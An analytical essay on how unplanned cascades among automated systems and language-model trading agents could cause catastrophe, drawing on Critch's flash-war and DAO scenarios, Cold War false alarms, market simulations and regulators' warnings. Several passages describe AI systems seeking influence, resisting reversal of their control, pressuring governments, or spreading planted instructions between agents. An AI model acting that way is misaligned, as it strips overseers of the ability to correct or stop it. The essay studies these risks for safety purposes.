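*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes several scenarios in which humanity dies out although no single person or AI system causes it. Critch calls the common element a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that continues when a participant is disturbed and does not depend on which participant carries out which step. A harmless example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and whoever is in front leads.

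Critch's main example is competition between companies. Firms adopt software that manages their staff, and firms that refuse fall behind. The most automated companies start trading mainly with one another, and eventually they use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines do not. Critch tells three versions of this story. In one, companies automate their managers first, and in another they start with their engineers. In the third, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with strict rules lose business and relax them. All three end the same way because each step gives a competitive advantage to whoever takes it.

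If Critch is right, shutting down one company or correcting one AI system would achieve little, since a rival would take its place. In the Amazon loop, by contrast, either bookseller could have ended the loop by switching off a program, because no other seller was ready to apply the same rule.

The story assumes that competition punishes every firm that holds back. One reader, who assigns the post to every researcher they mentor, found this assumption unconvincing because large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may object to automation. The same reader praised Critch for showing that the danger "is not about agency", but another replied that the biggest problems do concern agency and that the post distracts from them.

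Critch's "flash economy" story cannot settle that dispute, because its organisations pursue goals. In the story, a company releases software for creating decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), programs that arrange business deals and take a share of the profit in a digital currency. Five exist by day 30 and dozens by day 60. Some set up anonymous news sites and leak true information that makes companies more willing to deal with the DAOs. The DAOs build well-defended factories before governments can agree on a response, and armed drones visit national leaders to press them to give up their nuclear weapons. In the second year, factories that build more factories begin to cover the Earth.

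These DAOs find new routes when something obstructs them, so they are goal-directed agents. None of them plans human extinction, which is Critch's point. But the story does not show that a catastrophe could happen without goal-directed agents, because governments could probably have seized the first factories if the DAOs had been unable to plan around opposition. The story also unfolds over more than a year, so people have time to notice what is happening, but most welcome it because the DAOs are giving away houses and food.

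### Flash wars

Critch's "flash war" requires much simpler programs, which need no goals and can be as simple as a burglar alarm. Two countries watch each other's weapons, and each threatens to annihilate the other if attacked. In the first version, each country's detection system retaliates automatically. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone.

However, people had deliberately connected the alarm to the weapons to make their threat believable. Because of that connection, one fault was enough to start the war, which nobody had planned. The owners in the four episodes never made a comparable choice.

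In the second version, people monitor the detection systems and have public orders to retaliate if they see an attack. A malfunction gives one team false information, and the result is the same. Critch concludes that deterring threats with threats is an essential cause of the war, whether a person or a program carries out the response.

The two versions are equally dangerous only if people believe every alarm. Suppose each country's system has a 1% chance per year of producing a convincing false alarm. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one false alarm from the two systems is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%. With automatic retaliation, that is also the chance of war. If people recognise 99 out of 100 false alarms, the chance of war falls to about 0.6%. These percentages are invented, but they show how much an independent human check can reduce the risk. People who can only read the faulty screen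 and follow their orders do not provide that check.

Speed is one reason a country might give up this protection. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, discusses this on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Since at least the 1980s, some armed forces have had automatic defences against missiles that arrive too fast for people to respond. Scharre expects this kind of machine warfare to spread over several decades, until swarms of drones fight along an entire front and commanders can adjust only the drones' general instructions. A country that distrusts such machines may still adopt them if its enemy's machines are faster. Scharre asks whether this could lead to a "flash war", in which weapons react to each other and escalate as trading programs have done in flash crashes.

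Escalation is harder to stop in war than in markets. An exchange can pause trading for everyone because it matches all the orders, but nobody has that authority over two opposing armies. Scharre made this point in Foreign Policy (2018) and repeats it in the interview. An army that pauses alone risks defeat. Even so, Rodriguez, who conducted the interview, reports in a summary that Scharre considers some form of "circuit breaker" vital because he thinks governments are unlikely to ban autonomous weapons. Rodriguez also reports that AI will probably be adopted fastest and most dangerously in cyberwarfare, because it already moves at machine speed and does not have to wait for troops or supplies.

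A country may also remove people from a decision because a threat is more believable if nobody can call it off. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives the example of Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", an automatic and largely irrevocable system that the Soviet Union developed to guarantee a nuclear launch even if its leaders were incapacitated. Knight Capital had no effective way to stop its software because of poor engineering, whereas a system like Perimeter is deliberately hard to stop, partly because this helps deter an enemy.

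### What stopped the nuclear false alarms

The Cold War provides a partial test of the flash war scenario. Between 1979 and 1983, US and Soviet warning systems gave at least five false alarms of nuclear attack.

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, reported a Soviet attack. A technician had mistakenly inserted a training tape that simulated one, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. The computer then sent the simulated data to the main US warning centres, a step that *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* (Wright, 2016) calls inexplicable. US bomber and missile forces went on full alert, and an airborne emergency command post took off (Kimball, 2019).

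Staff checked the warning against radars and against satellites that could detect missile launches almost anywhere on Earth. Neither showed an attack, so staff cancelled the alert, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. Officials had been sceptical from the start because relations with the Soviet Union were fairly calm.

On 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip produced another false warning of nuclear attack. Missile crews received preliminary launch warnings, and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. But the number of incoming missiles on the screens jumped from 2 to 0 to 200, which helped the operators recognise the mistake, according to The Black Vault's *False Nuclear Attack Warning June 3 1980*. UPI (2019) counts three false alarms in May and June of that year.

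*Nuclear weapons AI and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a reconstruction based partly on declassified documents, notes that accounts of the June incidents differ. Sources even disagree about when an aide woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, with news of an attack. Kimball dates the call to June 1980, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* places it in November 1979.

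The best-known false alarm came on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported five US missiles. In Scharre's account, Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted the report because the system was new and might not work properly, and because he thought a real US attack would involve far more than five missiles. He called the operators of the early-warning radars, who saw nothing. He told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning, though he later said he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even.

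In all three years, people had evidence independent of the warning. Some of their checks could have been automated. A program could require radar and satellite data to agree, or reject a missile count that jumps from 0 to 200. Petrov's doubt about an attack with only five missiles would have been harder to program. Scharre argues that an automated system would have followed its instructions without checking whether a new sensor was reliable.

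Having a person present is not enough, though. In 2003, an automated US missile defence system shot down a British plane in the Iraq war and killed both people on board. Hammond and colleagues report that the operators had one minute to override the system but trusted it. Petrov was able to act as a check because he distrusted his equipment.

Five harmless false alarms are also too few to show that people will catch the next one. Even if people failed to recognise 30% of such alarms, they would have a 17% chance of catching all five. The record is biased, because a false alarm that led to nuclear war might have left few people to report it.

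None of these alarms became an interaction cascade between the two countries, but one might have. If Soviet sensors had detected US bombers preparing for take-off, Soviet forces might have gone on alert too, and US analysts could have taken that as confirmation of the original warning. Automatic systems on both sides would have completed this loop faster. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, learned of the 1979 mistake and complained to President Carter of its "tremendous danger", UPI reports.

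### Many systems failing together

Outside war, a catastrophe would probably require many systems to fail at the same time. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes how this could happen. As automation spreads, people correct small failures and so prevent medium-sized ones. They also come to depend more on the automated systems, until society could no longer recover if many failed together. A war, cyberattack or natural disaster then puts the systems in conditions unlike those they were trained in, and one failure leads to another. People's earlier success adds to the danger, because it leaves them with few medium-sized accidents to learn from.

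Up to this point in Christiano's story, nobody has planned anything. But the story also includes AI systems that have come to seek influence and cooperate only while cooperation benefits them. Once society cannot recover, they have less reason to cooperate. These systems are the reason so many failures happen together and people cannot reverse them, so an unplanned cascade would need another explanation for both. In the discussion below the post, however, Christiano wrote that in his median expectation people would align AI well enough to avoid catastrophe.

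Shared software could make systems fail together even if none of them seeks influence. Hammond and colleagues warn that a handful of AI models could one day make decisions for a vast number of seemingly different agents. If 10,000 agents each buy or sell one share, independently and at random, purchases and sales nearly cancel out, leaving a typical imbalance of about 100 shares (the square root of 10,000). If the agents all run the same model and respond to the same news, they may all sell, leaving an imbalance of 10,000 shares.

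Reid and colleagues describe a similar problem in shopping. One seller cuts a price slightly, and many customers' AI agents switch to that seller at once. The seller responds, and all the agents then act on that response. Bank runs and flash crashes have long worked this way. Reid and colleagues think AI agents could create such loops, at similar speed and scale, outside high-frequency trading.

Programs that learn can be unstable for other reasons. Hammond and colleagues cite mathematical work in which chaos, where tiny differences at the start lead to very different results later, becomes normal as the number of learning agents grows. A small change, such as the arrival of new agents, can also cause a phase transition, an abrupt shift in how the whole system behaves. Most of this research concerns small, abstract games, and Hammond and colleagues knew of no chaotic behaviour among leading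 AI systems.

Instability also isn't always dangerous. A price that jumps unpredictably between $9 and $11 is a nuisance, but comparable jumps in a power grid's voltage could destroy equipment. Chaos makes a system harder to test in advance, but the harm depends on what the system controls.

*The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* (Chiodo and Müller, 2025) gives an example involving electricity. Several companies each control their customers' car chargers and appliances, and switch them on when demand is lowest. Each company's program may choose 2 a.m. without data on what the others have chosen. A million 7-kilowatt chargers would add 7 gigawatts of demand at once, about as much as several large power stations produce. The grid could fail and take down the communication networks that the companies need to switch the chargers off.

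This is the published example most like the four episodes, since it requires neither advanced AI nor a program whose goal is to cause harm. It also shows how a cascade can accidentally obstruct its own repair. But engineers can restart a grid as long as they can communicate and reach the equipment, so there would have to be further failures for this to become a catastrophe.

Chiodo and Müller doubt that people could monitor such systems. If the two booksellers' programs had updated ten times a second, a $20 book would have passed $2 million in under five seconds. They also point out that the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of systems. Ten systems form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190. Each pair is a place where a problem could arise, though the programs in most pairs may never affect each other.

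They therefore recommend automatic shutoffs, and argue that one party's shutoff is enough to stop or dampen a collision. That is true of two booksellers, but firms that stopped trading during the Flash Crash protected themselves and left the market with fewer buyers.

The threshold for a shutoff is also hard to choose. Chiodo and Müller suggest that a shutoff triggered at $1 million of trades a minute could have saved Knight. But Knight handled about a tenth of US share trading, and during the Flash Crash the whole market traded about $2.8 billion a minute. Even at a hundredth of that market volume, Knight's normal trading would have exceeded the limit.

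### Why cascades usually burn out

The known cascades ran into limits. A trading firm can keep losing money only until its capital and credit run out. Falling prices eventually attract buyers, as they did in the Flash Crash. A loop with a gain above 1 therefore grows only until it uses up whatever it feeds on or sets off a negative loop that opposes it. Much of the damage was also reversible. Exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades, the booksellers typed in new prices, and AnomieBOT restored the deleted references.

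The programs also did nothing to protect themselves. When Cyberbot II's owner switched it off, it did not move to another server or argue that its work was important. A goal-directed agent might do either if staying active helped it achieve its goal. Christiano describes an extreme version in a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI risk. He says that once people have delegated most of the world's work to AI systems, the systems could clearly stop anyone who tried to reverse the change. The programs' lack of resistance is a strong reason to expect an unplanned cascade to be less dangerous than a power-seeking AI system, even if both initially do equal damage.

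Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that ordinary engineering can control such accidents. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute lists methods that other industries already use. These include circuit breakers and fail-safes, which return a malfunctioning system to a safe state, and "least privilege", which gives each program only the access it needs. Designers can also make actions reversible.

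They do not want a person to approve every decision, because that person either starts approving decisions without checking them or loses out to a less careful competitor. For the few tasks that need superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers can automate the fast part and leave people in charge of the rest.

The four episodes support much of this argument. A circuit breaker interrupted the fall in the E-mini, and Wikipedia's saved versions made the bots' edits reversible. A binding limit on Knight's router would have prevented nearly all of the firm's loss. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to test AI in less important work before trusting it with serious decisions, and they think companies will have good reasons to avoid accidents. They find that the more cautious developers of self-driving cars have done better. Waymo became the leader, while safety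 problems contributed to the failures of Cruise and of Uber's self-driving unit.

Both expectations are weaker for cascades than for single systems. A test of one bookseller's program would have shown sensible prices until the program began reacting to the other bookseller's prices. The incentive to avoid accidents also depends on knowing who caused them. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves contrast cars with social media, where researchers still dispute what harm the products do and companies have had less reason to improve them. The causes of a cascade are similarly hard to establish. Regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation of the Flash Crash, and economists were still arguing about it years later.

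Several layers of protection may also protect less than they appear to. Dung and Mai (2025) argue that the value of this approach, called "defence in depth", depends on how far the safeguards' failures are correlated. Three safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together once in a thousand cases if their failures are unrelated, but once in ten if they all fail for the same reason. At Citigroup in 2022, for instance, one missing price feed corrupted the order's value on the trader's screen and also caused a warning to omit that value.

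Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their optimism could prove wrong. One AI agent that controlled almost every consumer device might cause a catastrophic loss of data, which is one reason they favour decentralisation. Decentralisation makes a single fault less likely to affect everyone, but it can leave nobody able to stop a cascade, as in the currency market. Their analysis also excludes military AI, so it does not cover the flash war.

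### When nobody can repair the damage

Even a cascade that is easy to stop could be a catastrophe if its first effects are permanent. An exchange can cancel a trade, but nobody can reverse the deaths from a nuclear explosion, even if the cascade that caused it stops by itself a minute later.

Reversible damage still needs someone able to reverse it. The exchanges could cancel trades in 2010 because they still had their records, staff and authority to do so. Knight survived long enough to merge because other firms had $400 million to invest in it. A disaster that also disabled the exchanges or ruined Knight's investors would have prevented these remedies.

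*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) considers how society might lose this ability to recover. In a polycrisis, several harms interact and do more damage together than they would separately. For example, AI could increase unemployment, spread disinformation and help criminals carry out cyberattacks. Inequality might then cause unrest, disinformation might prevent people from agreeing on a response, and repeated emergencies might exhaust governments. At the worst times, Covid similarly left British hospitals with little capacity for anything else. Wealthy people might also escape the worst effects and so feel little pressure to act.

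A loss of repair capacity can create a growing backlog even if failures become no more frequent. If eight important systems fail each day and engineers can repair ten, no backlog builds up. If a crisis reduces their capacity to seven, the backlog grows by one system every day. If some of the broken systems are ones the engineers need for their work, capacity falls further and the backlog grows faster.

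Bales describes three ways a polycrisis could destroy humanity's long-term potential. A few people or countries could gain extreme power, society could gradually hand its decisions to competing AI systems, or AI systems could seize control. The first involves people who deliberately hold on to power, and the third requires AI systems that seek it. Only the gradual loss of control could happen without anyone aiming for it, and even then the AI systems pursue goals people gave them, such as making money for a company.

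Bales assumes that the polycrisis, unlike a fast cascade, would unfold slowly enough for people to understand and engage with events, and aims only to show that the danger is plausible enough to investigate. But Bales also notes that a weakened society would be more vulnerable to separate disasters, such as a pandemic or nuclear war. A sudden failure of automated systems could be another such disaster. An accident that would cause only brief financial losses in a healthy society might be a catastrophe for one already in crisis.

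### Four conditions

The reasons that earlier accidents stayed small suggest what a fast, unplanned catastrophe would need:

- **Irreversible action.** The cascade causes serious harm that nobody can undo, or destroys the means of undoing it.
- **No independent brake.** No person or device can stop it by using information and controls that the failure has left intact.
- **Failure across many systems at once.** Too little remains in working order to rescue the rest.
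- **Completion before people respond.** The decisive damage happens before anyone can understand the problem and act.

All four conditions matter. The missile defence system that shot down a British plane acted quickly and irreversibly, and its operators did not stop it. But the accident killed only two people because no other system failed with it. A nuclear war meets the third condition differently, since the explosions themselves destroy the hospitals, power stations and governments needed for recovery.

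| Case | Irreversible action | No independent brake | Many systems at once | Over before people respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash | Mostly no, though some investors kept their losses | Partly, as the E-mini had a circuit breaker but some shares kept falling | Partly, as the fall crossed several markets but stayed within finance | Largely yes |
| Knight Capital | Yes, but only money | Partly, as no automatic limit worked but staff could disconnect the router | No, one firm | Partly, as staff stopped the orders too late to prevent a ruinous loss |
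| Fly book | No | No, as either seller could change a price | No | No |
| AnomieBOT and Cyberbot II | No | No, as administrators could block either bot | No | No |
| Critch's automatic flash war | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the weapons' effects | Yes |

The Flash Crash came closest to catastrophe in breadth and speed, and Knight came closest in permanence. A larger version of either would not necessarily be a catastrophe. If the E-mini had fallen 50% instead of 5%, exchanges could still have closed and cancelled trades, although a long financial crisis might have followed. The programs would have been far more dangerous if they had controlled things like weapons or essential supplies instead of prices.

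The nuclear warning systems of 1979 to 1983 informed decisions about irreversible action, and leaders would have had only minutes to respond to a real attack. But people could still use their own judgement and evidence independent of those systems to stop a launch. Governments can decide whether a warning from one system is ever enough to launch a weapon, even though they cannot make a nuclear explosion reversible and may not be able to give themselves much more time.

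## Do today's AI agents behave enough like those programs for the comparison to hold?

The comparison holds well for how a crash spreads, but less well for how the individual programs behave. A language-model agent passes prices, news and its own notes to a large language model and carries out the action the model chooses. In simulations from 2026, hundreds of such agents reading the same news crashed a market, although none was trying to. But language-model agents are slower than the trading programs of 2010, sometimes recognise a false report or an absurd price, and adjust to what other traders do.

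| Property | Fixed-rule programs | Language-model agents | Effect on the chance of a cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response time | Milliseconds in markets, hours or days on Amazon and Wikipedia | Seconds to minutes per decision | Somewhat lower, but minutes are fast enough for a crash |
| Noticing an absurd result | Only through limits set in advance | Sometimes, depending on the model | Lower if the agent acts on what it notices |
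| Adaptation to other agents | Mostly fixed responses | Agents change strategy | Higher when following the crowd pays, otherwise often lower |
| Shared design | Similar rules and the same price data | A few models reading the same news | Higher when the news is false |
| Permitted action | One narrow task | Many tools, and text from strangers as input | Higher |

### Response time

When several language models discuss each trade, a decision can take minutes. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) measured about four minutes per decision for TradingAgents, a published design of this kind. They then tested whether agents that slow could still cause a crash.

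Three models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash) first decided what to do with 300 shares at various prices. In half the cases they also saw an unsourced report that the company was under investigation over its accounts. DeepSeek and Gemini always sold after the report and Luna did so 77% of the time, nearly always selling all 300. Up to 800 simulated agents with the same tendencies then traded one company's shares for an hour. Each agent made a decision every four minutes, at staggered times. Other traders, who knew each share was worth $100, bought whenever the price fell below that.

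Without agents, the false report lowered the price by 0.1%. With 100 DeepSeek agents, it caused a fall of at least 5% in 2% of runs, and with 200 agents, in 92% of runs. With 300 or more, the price crashed in every run, whichever model the agents followed.

The pace of selling explains most of this. The other traders bought 80 shares a second for each dollar the price was below $100, so a steady sale of *s* shares a second should lower the price by about *s*/80 dollars.

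| Seller | Shares sold | Time | Fall predicted by *s*/80 | Fall in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow sell program | 120,000 | 10 minutes | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Fast sell program, modelled on 2010 | 220,000 | 5 minutes | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| 400 DeepSeek agents after the false report | about 112,000 | 4 minutes | 5.8% | 9.6% |

The agents sold fewer shares than the slow program but did more damage, because they sold within four minutes. The price also fell further than predicted, probably because each agent sold everything in one order and the orders arrived in uneven bursts. When 200 agents split their sales into four orders each, the crashes disappeared, though 400 agents still crashed the market every time.

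Agents that made decisions more often would have done more damage. In the crash modelled on 2010, 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the fall from 9.2% to 17.3%, and to 35.9% when they made decisions every minute. Less regular timing made crashes less likely. When each agent had its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, the false report crashed a market of 400 agents in only 13% of runs, but it still crashed a market of 600 in 97%.

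The slower pace also made the US price bands ineffective, because a gradual fall may not trigger them. Wang and Saxena's version of the bands never paused trading in 300 runs with the false report.

These agents mostly followed a table of probabilities, but 200 agents crashed the market in nine runs out of ten whether they used the table or Luna made each decision live. A bigger limitation is that the simulated share was thinly traded and every agent owned it. In a market five times as deep, a crash took about 1,500 agents. The US broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts traded by AI agents by September 2026. About 1% of those accounts would make up 1,500 agents, but they would all have to hold the same share and respond alike.

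### Noticing an absurd result

The booksellers' programs had no way to detect that $23.7 million was a ridiculous price for a book. Language models are trained on enough text about books to detect this, but they differ in whether they act on such information.

Wang and Saxena replayed to AI agents four hoaxes that had moved real markets. In one, from 2013, hackers posted false news on the Associated Press's Twitter account, and shares lost $136 billion in minutes as automated systems acted on it. Luna did much better than those systems, keeping its shares in 318 of 324 decisions about this tweet and a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon. It usually explained that the news needed confirmation, whereas DeepSeek and Gemini nearly always sold.

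Gemini's result also depended on whether it recognised the hoax. When the 2013 tweet named Barack Obama, as the original did, Gemini often identified the hoax and sold in only 28% of decisions. When the tweet said "the President" instead, Gemini sold in 96%. All three models sold everything after a fake press release that had cut the technology company Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion in 2000. A model that recognises a famous hoax may therefore still trade on a new one.

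An absurd price is a different test, because the agents can calculate what the asset is worth. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, repeated a laboratory experiment in which six people forecast a price over 50 rounds. The asset was worth 60, and the price in each round was

price = (average forecast for the next round + 3)/1.05.

The price is 60 if all six agents forecast 60, and about 98 if they all forecast 100. Agents that repeated the latest price would therefore shrink any gap between the price and 60 by about 5% at each step, a loop gain of 0.95, so a bubble requires agents that expect the price to keep rising.

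Five of the 15 models produced bubbles, in which the price stayed above 300 for at least three rounds. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini produced them every time. GPT-5 Mini and two Gemini models kept the price at or very near 60, and the other seven models produced smaller errors without a bubble. People had produced bubbles in five of six markets, so the worst models were about as prone to them as people.

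Ouyang and Sui (*Dissecting AI Trading*, 2026) found a similar spread among 14 models in markets where 20 agents traded a share worth 14. With Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, the price typically differed from the share's value by more than 10. With Llama 3.3 70B, a newer model of the same size, it typically differed by about 0.2. A safety test of one version may therefore reveal little about the next.

Larger models do not always trade more sensibly. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found in an auction experiment that the smallest model tested produced the markets that were most efficient and most like those of human traders.

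### Adaptation to other agents

Profnath's program would have multiplied its rival's price by 0.9983 forever. It was non-adaptive in Hammond and colleagues' taxonomy, whereas a language-model agent can change its strategy when the old one stops working. Adapting might break a loop, but it can also draw a sensible agent into one.

Saxena and colleagues put a single Gemini 3 Flash agent in a market with five agents running Qwen3-14B, a model that always produced bubbles. Gemini had forecast 60 in every round when grouped only with copies of itself. In the mixed market, it began at 60, then tried to predict the others' forecasts and followed the price upwards. It scored higher than the Qwen agents and made the bubbles sharper. GPT-5 Mini also moved away from 60, but more cautiously, which dampened the swings and reduced its earnings.

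Gemini's behaviour was rational under the experiment's rules, which rewarded accurate forecasts of the price even when the price was absurd. Real traders face much the same incentive as long as they expect to sell before the price falls. An agent that recognises a bubble may therefore join it, so spotting bubbles protects the market only if the agent also gains by betting against the crowd.

Mixing models also made the result harder to predict. When each of the six agents ran a different model, about half of the 50 runs produced a bubble, although only two of the models produced one on their own. Some bubbles began after 25 calm rounds, so a short test could easily have missed them.

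The agents in Ouyang and Sui's markets expected recent price rises to continue, as human investors often do. But people often fail to trade on their forecasts, out of caution or inattention, while the agents acted on theirs much more consistently. If human inertia slows bubbles, replacing people with agents that lack it would remove that restraint. The agents' owners can partly compensate through prompting, since prompts written to suppress particular biases made the bubbles smaller, while prompts that encouraged those biases made them larger.

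### Shared design

Many agents are safer than one only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each agent's error has variance σ², and the average correlation between two agents' errors is ρ. The variance of the average error of *N* agents is

(1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ².

The first term disappears as *N* grows, but the second remains however many agents there are.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026) estimated the second term in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* by giving seven models the same 64 trading decisions. They removed the part of each answer that responded to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, then compared the remainder. A single model's variance was 0.021, of which 0.010 could not average out. The correlation was therefore about 0.48, so any number of such models count as at most about two independent ones.

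The correlation was higher between more capable models. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference, so buying models from several suppliers may give less protection than it seems to. The link with capability is tentative because the 21 pairs came from only seven models, and a single unusual model would affect six pairs. However, Ross and colleagues cite larger studies outside finance. In one, Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that they agreed on about 60% of wrong answers. Random mistakes on a question with three wrong options would match a third of the time.

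Agreement among agents can also steady a market. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which language models gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The models had a reasonable estimate of the asset's value, and the price followed the true value more closely as their share grew. Then every agent received eight comments per round claiming that the estimate was 25–30% too high. In markets made up entirely of language models, the average price error rose to between five and seven times that of random traders alone. But the comments also instructed the agents to trade on the lower figure, so the test measured obedience as well as judgement. It also used only three runs per setting.

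Mixing the three models in equal numbers did not protect Wang and Saxena's market from the false report either. The market crashed in 92% of runs with 200 agents and in every run with 400. The mixture helped more when prices fell for other reasons, since Luna did not sell just because prices were falling. In the crash modelled on the one in 2010, 400 mixed agents deepened the fall to 12.8%, while DeepSeek agents alone deepened it to 17.3%.

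Even when a market has the same number of agents running each model, some models may place more orders than others. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, ran markets with five agents from each of three model families and changed only how a company's announcement was presented. When the text explained a round of layoffs, agents using Mistral's model traded at 75% of opportunities instead of 14%, and their share of orders rose from 17.5% to 57%. This suggests that a regulator who counts installed models could overestimate how varied the trading will be, though the experiment did not measure the effect on prices.

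The programs of 2010 also shared a weakness, since many firms had set their systems to pause under similar conditions. On top of this, language models interpret news in similar ways, which makes a cascade more likely when the news is false or misleading and may make one less likely when the information is good.

### Breadth of permitted action

Knight's router could only send orders, and Cyberbot II could only edit pages. A language-model agent may also run code, send messages and move money. Wang and Saxena inspected the published code of seven trading designs and found two that ran model-written code on the owner's computer without isolating it. None of the seven had code outside the model to enforce a limit on losses or holdings. These are research prototypes that aren't connected to an exchange, but anyone who connects one to a broker would have to add such limits. A broker's own checks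 might not help, because an order for 300 shares looks harmless by itself.

Language-model agents can also spread problems by sending each other instructions, whereas the booksellers' programs exchanged only prices. If ten agents read a message and each has more than a one in ten chance of obeying it and passing it on, the loop gain exceeds 1 and the instruction spreads. Wang and Saxena calculate from published test results that one compromised agent could start such an outbreak through a channel with ten readers, even if all ten ran the most resistant model in one recent test.

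*Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, a November 2025 essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, centers its argument on the danger from agents "of all different kinds". In its fictional disaster of 2028, small investors' agents invent thousands of strategies for exploiting the turmoil, and these strategies react to one another until all markets close.

The simulations only partly support this. The crashes in Wang and Saxena's simulations came from agents that behaved alike, although the mixed markets in Saxena and colleagues' experiment show that variety can also produce surprises. The essay also proposes that AI companies test how their models behave with other companies' models and publish the results. The experiments suggest that these tests would find problems that are missed when each model is tested alone.

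### What regulators have observed and what they fear

Financial firms already use AI agents widely, but seldom without restrictions. In a Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority survey published in October 2026, 46% of firms that answered in full had agents that could act within set limits, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). The Bank's Financial Policy Committee considers the use of agents in systemically important functions still limited. The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* lists fraud detection, customer service and back-office work as existing uses. St. Clair's *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (2026) reports that professional traders expect to keep their jobs for a while, partly because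 an agent might go rogue.

The warnings concern what could happen as these limits loosen. In June 2026 the Bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden said that agents could amplify volatility if they all responded to similar prompts in the same way, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* (2026). In November the Financial Policy Committee added that agents could speed up withdrawals of deposits and investments, even if each one worked as intended. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) also cites recent incidents that showed how hard it is to control agents and their interactions. Those incidents are evidence about AI agents in general, and the Bank is still studying how agents would affect trading. It is testing for herding that could amplify sell-offs, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing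 AI risks to financial system* (2026), and its Project Logos simulates markets in which AI agents manage portfolios.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation internationally, has a similar concern. Its June 2026 consultation warned that shared models, data and suppliers could lead firms to act alike and deepen a downturn, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. The FSB has since settled on 12 practices for financial institutions, on subjects such as management oversight, testing and incidents. They apply to each firm separately, so they suit an accident like Knight's better than one like the Flash Crash.

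### How long does it take to stop an agent?

OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The most intense trading of the Flash Crash lasted 14 seconds, from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27. A halt ordered at 2:45:13 might not have taken effect until 2:45:48, 15 seconds after the exchange's automatic pause had ended and E-mini trading had resumed.

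Thirty-five seconds would have been quick enough for Knight. In that time, at its average pace, the router would have made about 50,000 more trades and added about $86 million to the firm's positions, roughly 1% of the final total. Knight's problem was the delay before anyone decided to disconnect the router, which comes on top of any halt time. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a related concern among members in February that agents might shorten decision times so much that kill switches and the usual ways of alerting senior staff would struggle to keep up. Wang and Saxena cite a survey in which 72% of US banks lacked either kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting the models' failures.

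Slow agents give people more time to act, but people may not see a reason to. In one of Wang and Saxena's runs, the price stayed at $100 for four minutes after the false report while the agents deliberated, so anyone watching only the price would have seen nothing wrong. About 15% of the agents would have traded during a 35-second halt. That would have left most of the shares unsold, but only if someone had ordered the halt as soon as the selling started.

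An automatic rule removes the human delay. Wang and Saxena tested one that blocked the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall, without consulting a language model. With 400 agents, it reduced the average fall after the false report from about 9.6% to 1.1%. It also caused between zero and about two and a half false alarms per calm hour, depending on the model.

The effect depended heavily on the rule. A trading freeze that stopped an agent after a 3% loss kept the agents from deepening the crash modelled on 2010. When the agents used stop-loss orders at the same threshold instead, each sale triggered more sales, and the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The freeze worked in a market whose other traders always kept buying shares below $100. On 6 May 2010 many of the buyers left the market, and a freeze on AI agents would not have brought them back.
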